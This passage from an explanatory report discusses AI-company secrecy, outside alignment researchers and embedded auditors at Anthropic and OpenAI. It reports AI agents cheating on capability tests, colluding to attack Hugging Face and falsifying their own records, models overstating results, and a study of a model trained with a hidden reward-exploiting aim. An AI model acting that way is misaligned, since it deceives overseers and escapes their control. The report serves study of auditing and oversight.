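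Kokotajlo also objects that, even if the system turned out to be aligned, the few people in control of it would have unprecedented power over everyone else. Even well-meaning leaders might be tempted to use that power, if only to avoid a trial for risks they had taken earlier. Telling the public what the system can do would make it harder for them to do so.

He now thinks secrecy would achieve little. He argues that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, so an announcement would not speed them up much. China's government would find out about the project anyway, just as the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while most of Congress did not.

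The comparison supports only part of this, because the Soviet Union gained mainly from the technical details its spies stole, not from knowing that the project existed. A rival that knows an AGI project exists may still be far from knowing how to copy it.

### Ten thousand outside researchers

Kokotajlo wants companies to keep secret the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run the model without restrictions. But he wants companies to announce what their best systems can do, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to every model they are using internally. The researchers would look for dangerous behaviour and work on alignment, and the company would monitor the researchers heavily. Each company would also publish a safety case, a document arguing that its systems don't endanger the public, and let its employees criticise it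 openly.

Under this plan a company would hide the system but not the problem, which would keep most of the benefit of openness.

Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He doesn't explain these figures, but ten thousand people would be about 250 times as many as a group of forty. The table shows how many times faster a solution would come in the cipher model at different values of *a*, which measures how much extra people add.

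| Value of *a* | With 10 times as many people | With 1,000 times as many people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times faster | 4 times faster |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times faster | 32 times faster |
| 0.9 | 7.9 times faster | 500 times faster |

Alignment probably belongs towards the higher end, at least for now. Researchers don't agree on where to begin, and in the programming contests extra people helped most when nobody knew which approach would work. However, Kokotajlo's outsiders would have only black-box access, so they could send a model inputs and read its outputs but not look inside it. They couldn't do some kinds of alignment research that way.

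Ten thousand researchers couldn't keep a secret for long. If one in a thousand leaked each year, as in the cipher illustration, there would be about ten leaks a year. The plan could still work because the researchers would never have the weights. They could still misuse a model or describe how to provoke bad behaviour, so companies would have to monitor how they used it, and could have people read a small sample of their conversations. This risk also depends less on the number of researchers than on what each can do. Ten thousand people with a modest usage allowance are much easier to monitor than the general public.

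Kokotajlo accepts that under the plan the same few people, with the same biases, would still make the decisions. He hopes only that they would hear from a wider range of critics. The Soviet officials responsible for Chernobyl's reactor had also heard from critics, but those critics worked inside the system, and ten thousand people who can speak in public are harder to ignore.

### Would other companies speed up?

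Readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that he had considered foreign governments but not other American companies, which are probably not as good at spying as the Soviet Union was. A published list of a company's best results would show competitors which research directions work and help them persuade investors to pay for more research. With access to the model, competitors could also train their own models on its answers. In Bostrom's example, the leading company needs six months for safety work, and it might lose that time if it lost its head start this way.

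Defenders of the plan replied that people in the industry and their investors may already have a good idea of what is happening inside the leading companies, while the public and most officials can dismiss the rumours as hype. Secrecy would then mainly keep the news from people who might demand more caution. They also argued that a lead helps safety only if the company uses it for safety work. A company that is nine months ahead might use the time to test its system or to extend its lead to twelve months.

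Nobody has good evidence about which of these a company would do. It probably depends on the company, and it's hard to write a transparency rule that accounts for that. Ideally, information would flow only from the most reckless companies to the most careful ones. Under a rule that applies to everybody, it flows in both directions, and a voluntary promise may be worse, since careful companies are more likely to make one.

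How much a competitor learns also depends on what the company reveals. A report that a model deceives its users in certain situations does little to help a competitor build a better model. A description of the training method that caused the deception might help a lot, but it is also what an outsider would most need to fix the problem. Kokotajlo's plan works much better for reports of deception than for descriptions of training methods.

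### Can AI systems replace the missing outsiders?

A company might avoid this dilemma by having its own AI systems work on the problem. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter article written when AI companies were beginning to automate their research, predicted that the effective workforce of each leading American company would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, with almost all of this happening out of public view. A hundred thousand AI researchers would far outnumber Kokotajlo's ten thousand people, and using them would hardly add to the risk of a leak.

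The best evidence that secret work could succeed comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and a worldwide public effort had failed to prove it since 1859. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces a letter in which Alpöge says that he chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simpler problem, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

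djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the preceding few months.

The average result is less spectacular. OpenAI released solutions to open problems in October, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that its model had made progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 it attempted. Of those 372 results, 63 percent were full solutions, so the model solved about 6 percent of the problems. That is remarkable for a few hours of computing on each, especially as experts had already tried many of them. But a company with one critical problem can't move on to another when the model fails, as a mathematician can, so 6 percent would be a poor chance for the company.

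Mathematics also has an advantage that alignment lacks, because a computer can check each step of a proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. By the next day, independent mathematicians had used several checking programs to confirm that it was valid. An AI system that can test its own work like this can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that succeeds. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", and fears they will soon make AI better at building AI.

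Nobody has a program that checks whether an AI system is aligned. A company can test how its model behaves, but the hardest failures are those in which a model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. An AI system doing alignment research, if rewarded for better test results, might find a way to improve them without making the model better aligned. AI labour could already replace much of the outside help on parts of alignment that are easier to check, such as whether a training method makes one known fault less common.

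### Research that is harder to check

Two experiments in 2026 tested AI systems on research that has no simple test of success or that requires the system to invent the method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. In the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models being tested had never seen it. They could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best efforts achieved only 15 percent of the human technique's improvement.

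The models fell well short even though they could measure their progress in this case. But this was only one technique, and a clever one that most human researchers would not have invented on demand either. Owen and Bye also call these early results.

The other experiment, which Peter Kirgis and colleagues published in July, was closer to the situation of a company with a secret problem. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers about AI and gave them to AI agents, which had six days, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, and extra computing power. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

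The two agents could read the literature, set up the computers and run hundreds of experiments without help, but they were much worse at deciding what was worth doing. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, written by members of the research team, reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but soon dropped them because of poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and each spent less than half of its budget.

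A company that has run out of ideas needs somebody to propose an unexpected approach and pursue it long enough to find out whether it works. The agents proposed such approaches but didn't pursue them long enough. An outsider like Clifford Cocks, who solved GCHQ's problem in half an hour, would have helped more than hundreds of extra experiments.

However, two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. The results may also be going out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A company should therefore test its current models before assuming that they can't help.

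### An AI system as a judge of its own alignment

Even an AI that does brilliant research would be a doubtful replacement for outsiders if its own alignment were in question. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a company's best model has a fault that leads it to hide the fault. The company could ask a thousand copies of the model to look for the problem. The extra copies could catch careless mistakes, but they would all hide the fault if they had it, so the risk of missing it would still be at least 20 percent.

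A different model might catch it. An older model from the same company may be more trustworthy, but it is less capable and may have learned from much of the same data. A competitor's model would be more independent, but using it could reveal the problem to the competitor.

AI systems can misjudge their own work without deliberately hiding anything. In Epoch AI's experiment, the models' written reports overstated what they had achieved. The agents in Kirgis's experiment asked several AI review tools to assess their drafts. When the tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. A company that relied on such reports without outside checks could easily believe it had solved a problem when it hadn't.

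The AI reviewers in that experiment were more useful than the AI researchers. They noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found, though they usually criticized them more mildly. In ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's own review never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and continuing with the same approach. Someone free to abandon the approach could have made much better use of the same criticism.

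Outsiders would also benefit from AI help. Kokotajlo expects his ten thousand researchers to use the newest models for alignment research as well as look for faults in them. Better AI therefore doesn't necessarily make outsiders less valuable, provided they can use it too. When Alpöge announced his proof, other mathematicians could check it but could not use the internal models that had helped him find it. An outside alignment researcher in the same position has to study older models while the company works on problems in newer ones.

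## Does deeper access help outside auditors find problems in AI systems?

A company can let outside auditors study its newest models without publishing anything. What they find depends on how much the company lets them see and how long they have to look.

### What each kind of access can reveal

| What the auditor can use | What it can reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only (black-box access) | What the model can do, and faults that show in its answers | Faults that appear only with inputs nobody tried |
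| The model's written reasoning | Plans to cheat, or signs that the model suspects a test | Anything the model does without writing it down |
| Parameters and internal activity (white-box access) | Knowledge or tendencies the model doesn't express | Anything today's tools can't interpret |
| Training data | What training rewarded, and so where a fault may have come from | Faults with no obvious source in the data |
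| Internal documents | Failed tests and gaps in monitoring | Anything the company never recorded |
| Conversations with staff | Mistakes in the documents | Whatever staff don't know or won't say |

Even a simple measurement can depend on more than black-box access. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, with permission to read the model's full reasoning. METR tried to estimate the length of the software tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure, but an auditor who saw only which tests the model passed would have reported the higher one.

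METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly. If testers see less misbehavior in a later model, training may have made it better behaved or only better at avoiding detection. METR thinks testing a model before release can't show which, because an auditor would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell.

### A model with a hidden aim

In the best-known experiment on access, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it.

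The researchers first trained the model on fake documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score an AI model's answers during training. One invented flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It began doing whatever reward models would supposedly score highly, including things its training had never rewarded.

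None of the four teams knew about the aim or the training. Three could inspect the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth had only black-box access and didn't find it.

This is the result you would expect if deeper access helps, but four teams are too few to prove much. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the black-box team. With ten teams, five of them black-box, and five failures, chance alone would make the black-box teams the five that failed only once in 252 times. The successful teams had both white-box access and the training data, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

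The training data may have made the task too easy, since it included documents describing the flaws that the model had learned to exploit. A company worried about a real model is unlikely to find the model's hidden aim described in its training data. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised a similar objection. METR thought it unsurprising that auditors could catch behaviour so common and so easy to trigger, especially with access to the training data. It remained unclear whether they would catch something rare or subtle.

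Two tests in 2026 used real company systems. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's equivalent systems and had also found weaknesses.

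The testers were embedded evaluators, meaning outside auditors who work inside a company for weeks or months with some of the access an employee has. No second team had less access for comparison, so the tests can't show how much the access contributed. But someone who could only send questions to a public model couldn't have tested an internal monitoring system.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

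METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR read the full text, including passages removed from the public version, along with an internal review and some test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions.

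One assumption was about the model's written reasoning. A model penalised for writing down bad plans may learn to keep making them without writing them down. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

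This is the clearest case in METR's reviews of access exposing an error. METR needed permission to ask a question and someone at Anthropic willing to check the answer, but it didn't need to look inside the model. Anthropic's staff could have found the mistake at any time, but apparently nobody had a reason to look.

The two organisations still disagreed about what the reasoning showed. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might not need written reasoning to act on a simple bad motive, so it could do so without leaving much trace. But METR agreed that the overall risk was low.

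METR depended heavily on what Anthropic told it. To check for inconsistencies, it wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's official answers, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Over about three weeks, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked more than two dozen questions. METR says the removed passages had little influence on its conclusions.

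Anthropic's private answers were more useful. Some settled METR's objections, while others revealed small problems. Anthropic used an automatic check to find training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. The check had failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks, though people had looked over those. Anthropic also disclosed that a test of the model's ability to sabotage work unnoticed had faults, and that the true score was probably lower than the published one. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other tests contained errors.

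METR needed hardly any secret information to make its main objection to the report. It thought the model might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them, so a good result would prove less than Anthropic claimed. Part of its evidence came from its own testing, where it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and the previous model in five, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. Other outsiders had published further examples of bad behaviour.

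METR also objected to how Anthropic had used a staff survey. The company reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. Anthropic had published the original answers in another document, so anyone who read both carefully could have made this objection.

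In May 2026, METR (2026) published a harsher review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the evidence was inadequate and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". It still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field.

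METR similarly wrote in its review of the sabotage report that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. So in both reviews, evidence from after the release partly made up for what the reviewers couldn't learn through their access. An auditor has no such evidence about a model that a company uses only internally.

### Models that outsiders can't see

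METR's longest study at Anthropic looked at such models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed employees. The data included results from three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

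Deeper access mattered because someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress hadn't sped up apart from one jump, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The internal models make that hard to believe. The public learned something important about how quickly risks might grow, but Anthropic probably learned much less. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

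### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined the attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research could establish in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first invited them for two days and then asked them back twice.

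| Visit | Agent records available | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | How the agents organised themselves and reasoned, but with most of the relevant activity missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete history, including agents falsifying parts of their own records |

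The second visit gave the investigators more time but little new data. Much of the material had arrived late in the first visit. With two more days, they worked out roughly when events had happened, decoded many of the files that agents had shared, and began tracing messages to the agents that wrote them.

The investigators also learned from the tracing how much their records were missing. They took a random sample of messages and searched the records for the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI later traced six of the same 15, and estimated from a larger sample that the investigators had about 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set of records, and the investigators could link 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent. Other auditors could use the same check whenever they have two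 sets of records that should match.

With the fuller records, the investigators discovered that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name, usually that of the agent that had organised much of the work.

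OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't query it or reproduce its behaviour. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and how to correct it, which anyone hoping to solve the underlying alignment problem would have wanted to know.

### More records than anyone could read

Many of the 1,300 records were several million tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that models process). Even if each record had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free.

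The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. One overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could make deceptive behaviour sound innocent. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

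According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' reports were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Wijk and colleagues thought that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without the agents.

The investigators had the agents search the complete set for 12 kinds of behaviour, but for three of these they didn't have time to take in much of even the summarised analysis. OpenAI seems to have been generous with its records, and the investigators praised it for this. But a less honest company could hide a problem quite well by handing over all its records and allowing only two days to read them.

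### A week or two before release

Auditors who test a model before its release have often had about as little time. The figures below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects statements from companies and auditors.

| Model | Auditor | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
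| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

An AI model did much of the research for this list, and miclchen only spot-checked it. The list also leaves out tests of unpublished length, so the tests on it may not be typical. But every testing period on it is shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most tests of serious risks.

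Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, received a version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo's access may have been good enough, but it gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time.

### Would more time help more than more access?

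Suppose a model has ten faults, of which four are visible with black-box access and nine with full access. Each week, an auditor has a 20 percent chance of finding any given visible fault. These numbers are invented, and the example favors full access by assuming that extra records don't slow the auditor down.

| Time | Faults found on average with black-box access | Faults found on average with full access |
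|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 weeks | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 26 weeks | 4.0 | 9.0 |

An auditor who has one week and black-box access would gain more from three extra weeks than from full access. After four weeks, the auditor would gain more from full access than from another five months. Six of the faults can't be found with black-box access, however long the auditor has.

In tests just before a release, lack of time probably limits auditors more than lack of access at present, since many have had only a week or so. Access matters more for an incident inside a company, or a model that the company never releases, because outsiders have nothing to study without it.

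The two limits are connected, because secrecy uses up time. In the essay *Total research transparency would be nice*, someone who had just run a long assessment of several AI companies complains that auditors have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site at OpenAI but published almost four weeks after their first visit, partly because drafts kept going back and forth for comments and redactions.

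A larger staff would help too. Three people investigated the Hugging Face attack, and one person spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring. People with the right skills whom the companies will let in are probably scarcer than money. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

The risk of a leak doesn't seem to justify such small teams. At the rate in the cipher illustration, one leak per thousand people per year, 30 auditors would add about a 3 percent chance of a leak each year. Far fewer than 30 people have worked on any of these investigations. However, that estimate covers only people who talk, and secrets can also be stolen from an auditor's computers. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

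Some auditors are now getting more time. In late 2026 OpenAI announced assessments by four outside organisations, and Mother Jones reports that one of them, Apollo, will work inside the company for four months. METR had said in October that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Four months is probably long enough for Apollo to reach the limits of what OpenAI lets it see, which an auditor with only a week might never have done.

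## What do AI companies withhold from outside auditors, and on what grounds?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside auditors work inside their companies with about as much access as an employee has. By December the companies had announced agreements with five organisations. OpenAI's agreements give auditors much less access than an employee has, and Anthropic left most of the terms for later.

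### The promises of September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first promise on 12 September, in an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He called on every company with frontier models to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models are aligned, according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving evaluators more access.

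Six days later, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what would make such evaluators independent. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum terms are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds.

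On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to put controls on its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor to assess them, and have a board committee oversee the process. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line saying that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. For now the accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method.

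The accord calls for less than Amodei did. Its auditor assesses whether safeguards work, and a company could arrange that assessment without letting anyone follow its decisions or talk freely to its staff. thezvi notes that when OpenAI announced its own evaluators in November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

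Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's". They will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and releases them, and speak directly to employees. No other agreement describes access this broadly. But Anthropic also says that many details are still being worked out, and that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report. What it will withhold from Faculty won't be known until it settles those details.

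Faculty's independence is easier to judge. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The two companies had already formed a joint group in December 2025 to sell AI services to large companies, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, according to Anthropic (2025). The researchers' letter warned against this kind of tie, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. If Faculty publishes something damaging, Accenture could lose much more than its evaluation fee.

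Anthropic accepts that pooled or government money would be better in the long run, but says it is paying directly because the work is urgent. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* adds that Accenture will also evaluate other AI developers, which should make it less dependent on any one developer. The money could also ease the shortage of auditors.

Anthropic is also discussing a trial with METR, in which METR would use its own funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but AFP reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, doubt its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR accepts free use of AI companies' models. This is a weaker incentive to favor the companies than a fee, because METR needs the models for its tests, but a company could still make METR's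 work harder by withdrawing access.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research lab that evaluates AI models) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). OpenAI says they will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

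| Evaluator | What it can examine | What stays closed | Who picks the staff it can interview | Who can cut its text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Training, decisions about models, and staff, in principle | Not settled | Not announced | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators |
| Apollo, at OpenAI | Whether selected models would secretly work against their developers | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and dates | OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest people | OpenAI can remove confidential information, including evidence |
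| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Other training runs | Not announced | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models and documents OpenAI hasn't approved | OpenAI | OpenAI can remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Not announced | Not announced | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

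Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its researchers will spend four months testing four claims: that training didn't encourage models to work against their developers, that demanding tests can't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

To test the first claim, Apollo will see records of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says the records will include the rewards and whatever written reasoning is available. This improves on testing a finished model, which can't show how training shaped its behaviour.

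METR's assignment is narrower than it wanted. OpenAI will let METR sample checkpoints, training records and alerts from one very large training run, and choose what to look for there. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour. According to thezvi, it had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company. A fault caused by OpenAI's usual training methods would probably show up in its largest run, but one caused by how employees use the models might not. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two agreeing on its scope.

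Transluce will spend six weeks looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and another eight weeks are planned for early 2027. OpenAI then intends to give Transluce more models, along with information on how test results affect release decisions.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to correct problems during training. This looks much like contract work to thezvi. But Goodfire's agreement is also the only one of the four that mainly adds people who will try to solve alignment problems. The other three bring in people to check OpenAI's work. If they find a problem that OpenAI can't fix, nothing in the announced terms would let them take it to outsiders who might be able to.

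None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that criticism and OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Starting with a few narrow trials is a sensible way to learn how to do embedded evaluation, but it is not what Altman promised, and OpenAI has not said when or whether it will go further.

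### Who can cut a report

Access is of limited use to the public if the company controls what the auditor can publish. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, Reuters reported, citing two people who knew about the talks. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

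Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators who have worked with it before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. For new evaluators, it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, that it normally removes confidential information, and that evaluators can say whether it has made major cuts.

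Anthropic's distinction between new and established evaluators is odd. New evaluators are more likely to make mistakes or reveal something by accident, which is a reason for Anthropic to comment on their drafts, but a right of approval also lets it block accurate criticism. An evaluator may also need to please Anthropic to stop counting as new. Faculty has the largest budget of the evaluators, and if it counts as new, it will have the least freedom to publish.

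OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed extracts from the company's contracts with auditors who tested models before release. The auditors had to submit anything they wanted to publish for written approval. Confidential information included the outputs of any model that OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date, and anything the auditors discovered by using such a model.

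That clause mostly delays publication when a model is about to go on sale, but it could keep findings confidential indefinitely if OpenAI only ever uses the model internally. One of the extracts ends confidentiality for most information after two years, but not for trade secrets. The clause is therefore strictest for internal models, which outsiders have no other way to study. Transluce's agreement has a similar effect, since Transluce can't share its results on those models with the public.

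Apollo negotiated better terms with OpenAI, which can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. If Apollo found that a particular training task had taught a model to hide its mistakes, OpenAI might have the description of the task removed. Readers would still learn that something in the training had gone wrong, but other researchers could not check the finding or look for a remedy.

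Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects both organizations from the publication of gossip, but it also means that a true account can stay unpublished if the employee's word is the only evidence for it. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and the embarrassment might deter OpenAI from refusing without a good reason.

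Auditors also edit their own reports in response to companies. OpenAI removed non-public information from METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They stood by the findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that some of their decisions reflected a fear of discouraging companies from inviting auditors in after serious incidents. That caution may have been wise, since no law required OpenAI to invite them, but it means a company can influence a report without removing anything from it.

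The arrangement for METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5 was less restrictive. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic could review and edit the text, but METR approved the final version. METR also told readers that it had not assessed the model's alignment.

### Trade secrets and rivals

Companies set these limits mainly because an auditor might reveal trade secrets. That is a good reason to withhold some things, such as a detailed account of how a company trains its best model. But a person familiar with past audits told Reuters that an auditor needs much of the same information to find the source of bad behaviour. The two sides are therefore likely to argue over what to withhold, even when both act in good faith.

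The companies also worry that an evaluator will take what they learn to a rival. They have discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But employees already pose much the same risk, because AI researchers often move between companies and California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A temporary bar would be reasonable for an individual, but applying it to a whole organisation would have ruled out METR's work at both Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2026.

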